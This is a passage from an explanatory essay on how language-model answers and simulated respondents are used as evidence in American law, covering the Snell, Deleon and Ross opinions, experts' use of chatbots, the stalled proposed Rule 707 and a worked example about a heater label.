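The gains are small because they depend on how well the model predicts which people will say yes, rather than just the overall share. Suppose a model gives every buyer a 35% chance of misreading the label, and 35% of buyers do misread it. The model has the overall rate exactly right, but its predictions add nothing to a random sample because they are the same for everyone. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation between people, combining them with a sample of n people is about as informative as surveying n / (1 − R²) people without them. An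 R² of 10% is therefore equivalent to a sample about 11% larger. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* cites several studies in which personas explained little of the difference between individuals.

Whether this saves money depends on how much each response costs. In an online survey at $1.40 a person, the regulator could pay 15 more buyers for $21, which is simpler than collecting 10,000 profiles. If a random sample of 1,000 cost $50 a person, a gain of 15% would save about 130 interviews, or $6,500. A gain of 3% would save about $1,450, before subtracting the cost of the profiles and the analysis.

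Language models have an advantage on new questions, which are common in law, because they don't need earlier answers to the same question. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted individuals' ratings of their own health nearly as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 earlier answers. No such answers exist for a newly disputed label. However, age and income are probably better predictors of people's health than of how they read a label.

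The correction also applies only to the question the sample answered and the population it came from. When there is no time for a new survey, researchers can instead test a model on many past legal questions and use its typical error as the margin for the next one. Hou and Wang give an example in which such margins contain the truth 95% of the time overall, but 99% of the time for nine-tenths of the questions and only 59% of the time for the rest. A court would see the 95%, but the questions people go to court over are more likely to be in the difficult tenth.

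## How have courts, litigants and regulators used such answers, and under what rules?

American judges have asked chatbots what words mean and what is common knowledge, usually without a survey to check the answers against. In the three best-known cases, the chatbot's answer did not decide the outcome, and the side it supported lost.

| Case | Question to the chatbot | Answer | What decided the case |
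|---|---|---|---|
| *Snell* (2024) | Is installing an in-ground trampoline "landscaping"? | ChatGPT: yes. Bard: it depends on the definition | What Snell wrote when he applied for insurance |
| *Deleon* (2024) | What does "physically restrained" ordinarily mean? | Held back by force, barriers or devices | The court's own precedents |
| *Ross* (2025) | Is it harmful to leave a dog in a hot car? | Yes | Too little evidence about this dog and this car |

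### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell built an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After a child was hurt on it, he sought coverage for the claim under his insurance policy for "landscaping". (Researchers later tested models on the story of John the contractor, which has much the same facts.) In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer because Snell had stated in his application that he did not build recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

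Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the ruling but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping" before the court found this basis for its decision. Dictionaries left him unsure whether landscaping has to involve plants or make a place look better. Photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not explain why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning. It described changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", including paths and fences, and it answered yes when they asked whether the trampoline counted. Google's Bard answered that this was a matter of opinion.

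Newsom concluded only that models might be worth consulting alongside dictionaries. He later thought he should have asked only for the word's general meaning, because models are better suited to showing how people use a word than to applying it to a set of facts. That approach leaves the decision to the judge, but applying the word to the facts is also the hardest step, since a definition that includes fences does not settle whether it includes trampolines.

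He preferred models to surveys, which he called "wildly impractical" for judges and lawyers. A small online survey can be cheap, however. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy objects that he gave no data in his opinion for the claim that models can show how ordinary people use words. It recommends databases of real usage instead.

Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the same court considered the sentence of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. In a separate opinion, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) counted five other appeals courts that require more than pointing a gun and giving orders, and four that do not. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the longer sentence because its precedents required it, though Rosenbaum and Newsom thought those precedents were wrong.

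Newsom could not find a dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and Claude. When he repeated the question, Claude worded its answer differently. This worried him, so he asked three models the same question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The answers varied in wording and length, but he found a "common core" of physical force or physical objects. He came to see the variation as a strength, because ordinary people would not all use the same words either.

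But the models' wording varies largely because of a randomness setting, which is unrelated to differences between speakers. The common core is also less clear on the point that divides the courts. At least two of Claude's ten answers included blocking somebody's path, which robbers had done in two of the cases where other courts approved the longer sentence. Newsom did not ask whether pointing a gun at somebody counts as physical restraint.

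### A dog in a hot car

Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98°F (37°C) day in Washington, and a trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. On appeal, Shanker, Howard and Deahl (2025), in *Ross v. United States*, disagreed about whether common knowledge could make up for missing evidence. Judges Shanker and Howard thought it could not, so Ross won. Nobody had measured the temperature inside the car, all four windows were open a few inches, and the car seemed to be in the shade. An animal control officer who saw Cinnamon after her rescue thought the dog looked fine.

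Judge Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long in that heat with the windows down a few inches. ChatGPT answered that it was "very harmful". Deahl also asked about an older case, in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C). ChatGPT answered that the harm depended on the dog and the shelter. Deahl thought both answers matched common sense.

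The majority replied with its own query about another earlier case, in which the court had held that prosecutors failed to prove that a stolen ten-year-old car was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated the car's value at $3,000 to $5,000. Deahl then asked whether it was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and ChatGPT answered that this depended on the car's condition and mileage, so each side had found a question that produced an answer helpful to it.

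Neither side thought ChatGPT was a good guide to common knowledge. As Deahl pointed out, it can name the forty-first element (niobium), which few people can. Deahl used it for a more limited purpose, reasoning that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. But Deahl's question left out the shade and the officer's opinion of Cinnamon, both of which the majority relied on. Deahl thought there had been very little shade, but Ross's lawyer would surely have wanted to mention it.

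Newsom's two opinions were still central to the discussion in August 2026, when *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) reviewed the subject in Colorado Lawyer. It also describes a new article in which Newsom and his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, distinguish what words mean in the abstract from how people understand them in context. They think models may help with the second. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), a note in a Georgetown law journal, predicts that more judges will follow Newsom but calls widespread use of models undesirable for now.

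### When a judge asks in private

Newsom and the judges in *Ross* published their questions and the answers, which is much better than hiding them. But the parties apparently saw them only when they read the decision. Ross's lawyer could have questioned a witness about the shade at trial, but could not correct a question that a judge asked in chambers. If a judge consults a chatbot and does not mention it, the losing side will not know there is something to appeal.

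Whether a judge may do this depends partly on whether the question is one of law or fact. Judges routinely look up words in dictionaries without asking the parties, because the meaning of a statute is a question of law. They have less freedom with questions of fact, such as how shoppers read a label. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 201, a judge can accept a fact without proof only if nobody could reasonably dispute it, and the parties can ask to be heard. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct also prohibits judges from investigating facts on their own. A model's answer about ordinary meaning falls somewhere in between, since it helps answer a legal question by predicting what speakers would say.

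The model code allows a judge to get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert if the judge tells the parties beforehand and lets them respond. It is unclear whether a chatbot is an "expert" in this sense, but a judge who consults one could follow the same procedure. For factual questions, Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert. The expert must share any findings with the parties, and either side may question the expert under oath. A judge who wanted a forecast of public opinion could appoint a survey researcher to run the model and defend the choice of prompts.

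In *Ross*, Judge Howard wrote separately about the risks to the court. If a judge uploads briefs before the court has announced who will hear the case, the data could reveal the judge's identity. A draft could leak before the decision, and unredacted files could expose children's names or social security numbers. Howard also thought ignorance of the technology would be a poor excuse, because judges have a duty to be competent. The District's courts have set up a task force on AI, and the National Center for State Courts has a team that advises courts across the country.

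Howard approved of the queries in *Ross* because they were too general to reveal the court's deliberations and because nobody had left the decision to ChatGPT. But a question general enough to protect confidentiality can also leave out the facts that make the case difficult.

### Experts and their chatbots

Most evidence from models would reach an American federal court through an expert witness. Under Rule 702, whoever calls the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury or judge, that it rests on enough facts or data, that its methods are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. Lawyers call a hearing on these points a *Daubert* hearing, after the 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong.

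Several experts have had to explain their use of chatbots. One case followed a 2020 explosion in Houston that killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. According to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, an expert for the manufacturer 3M had asked ChatGPT for a report showing that the company was 0% at fault. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) adds that he handed over 350 pages of conversations with ChatGPT. In one, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" 3M tried to have him disqualified, but the plaintiffs called him to the stand. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M plans to appeal.

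In New York, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to check calculations of how much a delayed property sale had cost a beneficiary. Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that they would have to meet "strict standards", according to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*. That reply is weak evidence against the calculations, because a cautious assistant might give it even if every figure were right. A better objection was that the expert could not name any publication showing that people in his field accept such checks, as the accountants' association AICPA & CIMA reports. Schopf did not find the expert's testimony credible.

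Other courts have been more lenient. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a lawsuit over an axe in which an expert asked ChatGPT how best to attach the head to the handle. The court let him testify because he had already finished his report and ChatGPT only confirmed it. In another case, reported on The Volokh Conspiracy, an expert cited sources that an AI tool had invented. The court still thought his methods were sound and suggested that the other side could question him about the citations at trial.

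These experts all used a chatbot to write or check their own opinions. An expert who testifies that 40% of a thousand simulated shoppers misread a label could not defend the figure in the same way, because it comes entirely from the model.

### Why Rule 707 has stalled

Rule 702 is about witnesses, so it is less clear what happens when a lawyer offers a model's output without one. Proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap. Under the text that Law360 published, such output, including a simulated poll, would have to meet the same reliability requirements as an expert's testimony, with an exception for "basic scientific instruments".

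The American Bar Association called the proposed rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department also thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative future need, according to Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). Others feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If Roth is right, waiting for a rule does not keep such evidence out and leaves each judge to decide how to test it.

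The committee responsible for the federal rules of evidence discussed these comments on 7 May 2026 and decided not to advance the proposal. In June the committee above it sent the rule back for more study, according to a timeline from the law firm Proskauer. The evidence committee planned a small autumn conference on the draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

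Even if adopted, Rule 707 would not stop a judge from consulting a chatbot in chambers. It would apply to evidence that a party offers to the court, and in *Snell* and *Ross* no party had offered the chatbot's answers as evidence.

### Simulated juries and label tests

Lawyers can use models more freely when preparing for trial, because they don't have to show the results to a court. Reeves and Yeykelis (2026) describe a public contest between a human mock jury and a simulated one, held in Nashville in March 2026 at a seminar for defence lawyers. Lawyers and an actor playing the plaintiff presented an invented case. The audience then watched by closed-circuit link as local residents deliberated, while software analysed the same materials. The article is evidence that lawyers are being offered the technology, but it isn't independent evidence that the technology works, because Yeykelis runs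 Viewpoints.ai, a company that works on such simulations. A single case also couldn't show that it works, because software that guessed the winner at random would be right half the time.

Clients who cannot afford a mock trial with human jurors may have no alternative to a simulation, but a bad forecast can cost them money. Suppose a company can settle a $1 million claim for $300,000. If simulated jurors side with the company 80% of the time, it expects a trial to cost $200,000 on average and refuses to settle. If real juries would side with it only half the time, the trial would cost $500,000 on average.

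Arbel suggests that regulators could use models to test whether people understand a proposed disclosure. Marketing researchers already discuss using simulated consumers for early tests of this kind, and Arbel cites Sarstedt and colleagues (2024) on the opportunities and risks. Regulators have another reason to be interested, since the approval process for federal surveys presumably doesn't cover questions to a model. But no agency seems to have published a decision that relies on simulated consumers, and one that used a model instead of a survey would have trouble defending its decision in court.

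### Three safeguards and their weaknesses

Arbel wants models to serve as "a dictionary for reasonableness", which judges could consult but wouldn't have to follow. This proposal and Newsom's advice point to three safeguards. Anyone who relies on a model should disclose the model, the exact prompt and any personas they used. Both sides should be able to try other models and wordings. The court should treat the answer as one input among several.

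Disclosure works only if it covers every query. In *Snell*, *Deleon* and *Ross*, each query that a judge published supported that judge's argument. Newsom reported that ChatGPT's definitions fitted his own impressions. In *Ross*, the answers Deahl got supported his dissent, and the answer the majority got supported its doubts about ChatGPT. This may be a coincidence, but a judge who gets an unwelcome answer can leave it out. A complete log, like the one 3M's expert had to hand over, would be more informative than a few selected questions.

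Both sides can test a model only if it still exists. Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini when the court published *Snell*, so Snell's lawyers could not have put Newsom's question to Bard again. Models with open weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. They may be less accurate than the latest commercial models, but a court may reasonably prefer a slightly worse forecast that both sides can check.

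A judge who calls the answer "one input" still has to decide how much weight to give it. Newsom argues in defence that judges also have a lot of freedom when choosing between dictionaries and rarely explain their choice. That is a fair criticism of dictionaries, but it does not show that models are accurate. Grimmelmann and colleagues, quoted in Colorado Lawyer, consider models "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers".

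### One label, from complaint to verdict

Suppose buyers sue the heater company over the words "Safe to leave on overnight". They say the words made them expect a heater that switches itself off if it falls over. The company asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that no reasonable buyer would read the label that way.

How buyers read a label is a question of fact, and at this stage a judge normally looks only at whether the complaint is plausible. So the judge, though tempted, does not ask a chatbot. The judge finds the buyers' reading plausible and lets the case continue.

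Each side ran its own simulation. The buyers' lawyers asked a model whether the heater switches itself off if it falls over, and 48% of the simulated shoppers said yes. The company's lawyers asked what the label means, and only 6% mentioned switching off. Once both sides disclosed their prompts, it was obvious that the difference in wording explained most of the gap.

The judge tells the parties to agree on a single test before running anything else. They choose a model with open weights, a neutral question and a set of personas, and they agree to keep every answer. Half of the simulated shoppers see the real label, and the other half see it without the overnight claim, because some people expect any heater to have such a switch. The parties also try the method on ten older labels with existing survey results and find that its estimates differ from the surveyed effect by 12 percentage points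 on average.

The buyers' expert then runs the same test on 400 randomly chosen heater shoppers, 200 for each label.

| | Expect the switch, real label | Expect the switch, no overnight claim | Effect of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 9% | 15 points, with a typical error of 12 |
| Survey | 35% | 10% | 25 points, with a margin of error of about 8 |

Suppose the buyers have to show that the claim misleads at least 15% of shoppers. The model's forecast is exactly at that threshold, and its typical error is almost as large as the effect. The survey puts the effect between about 17 and 33 points, which is above the threshold.

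The company still wants its expert to present the forecast because it makes the case look close. At the Rule 702 hearing, the judge accepts that the logs are complete and that both sides agreed on the prompt. But the method was tested on only ten old labels and typically misses by 12 points, so it cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 15. The judge excludes the forecast and admits the survey. The company's lawyers can still cross-examine the buyers' expert in front of the jury about how she chose the shoppers and worded the survey question.

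The simulations were still useful before the trial. They showed both sides that the wording of the question would matter, and the buyers' expert could test drafts on the model before paying for 400 interviews. The company could have done the same before it printed the label.
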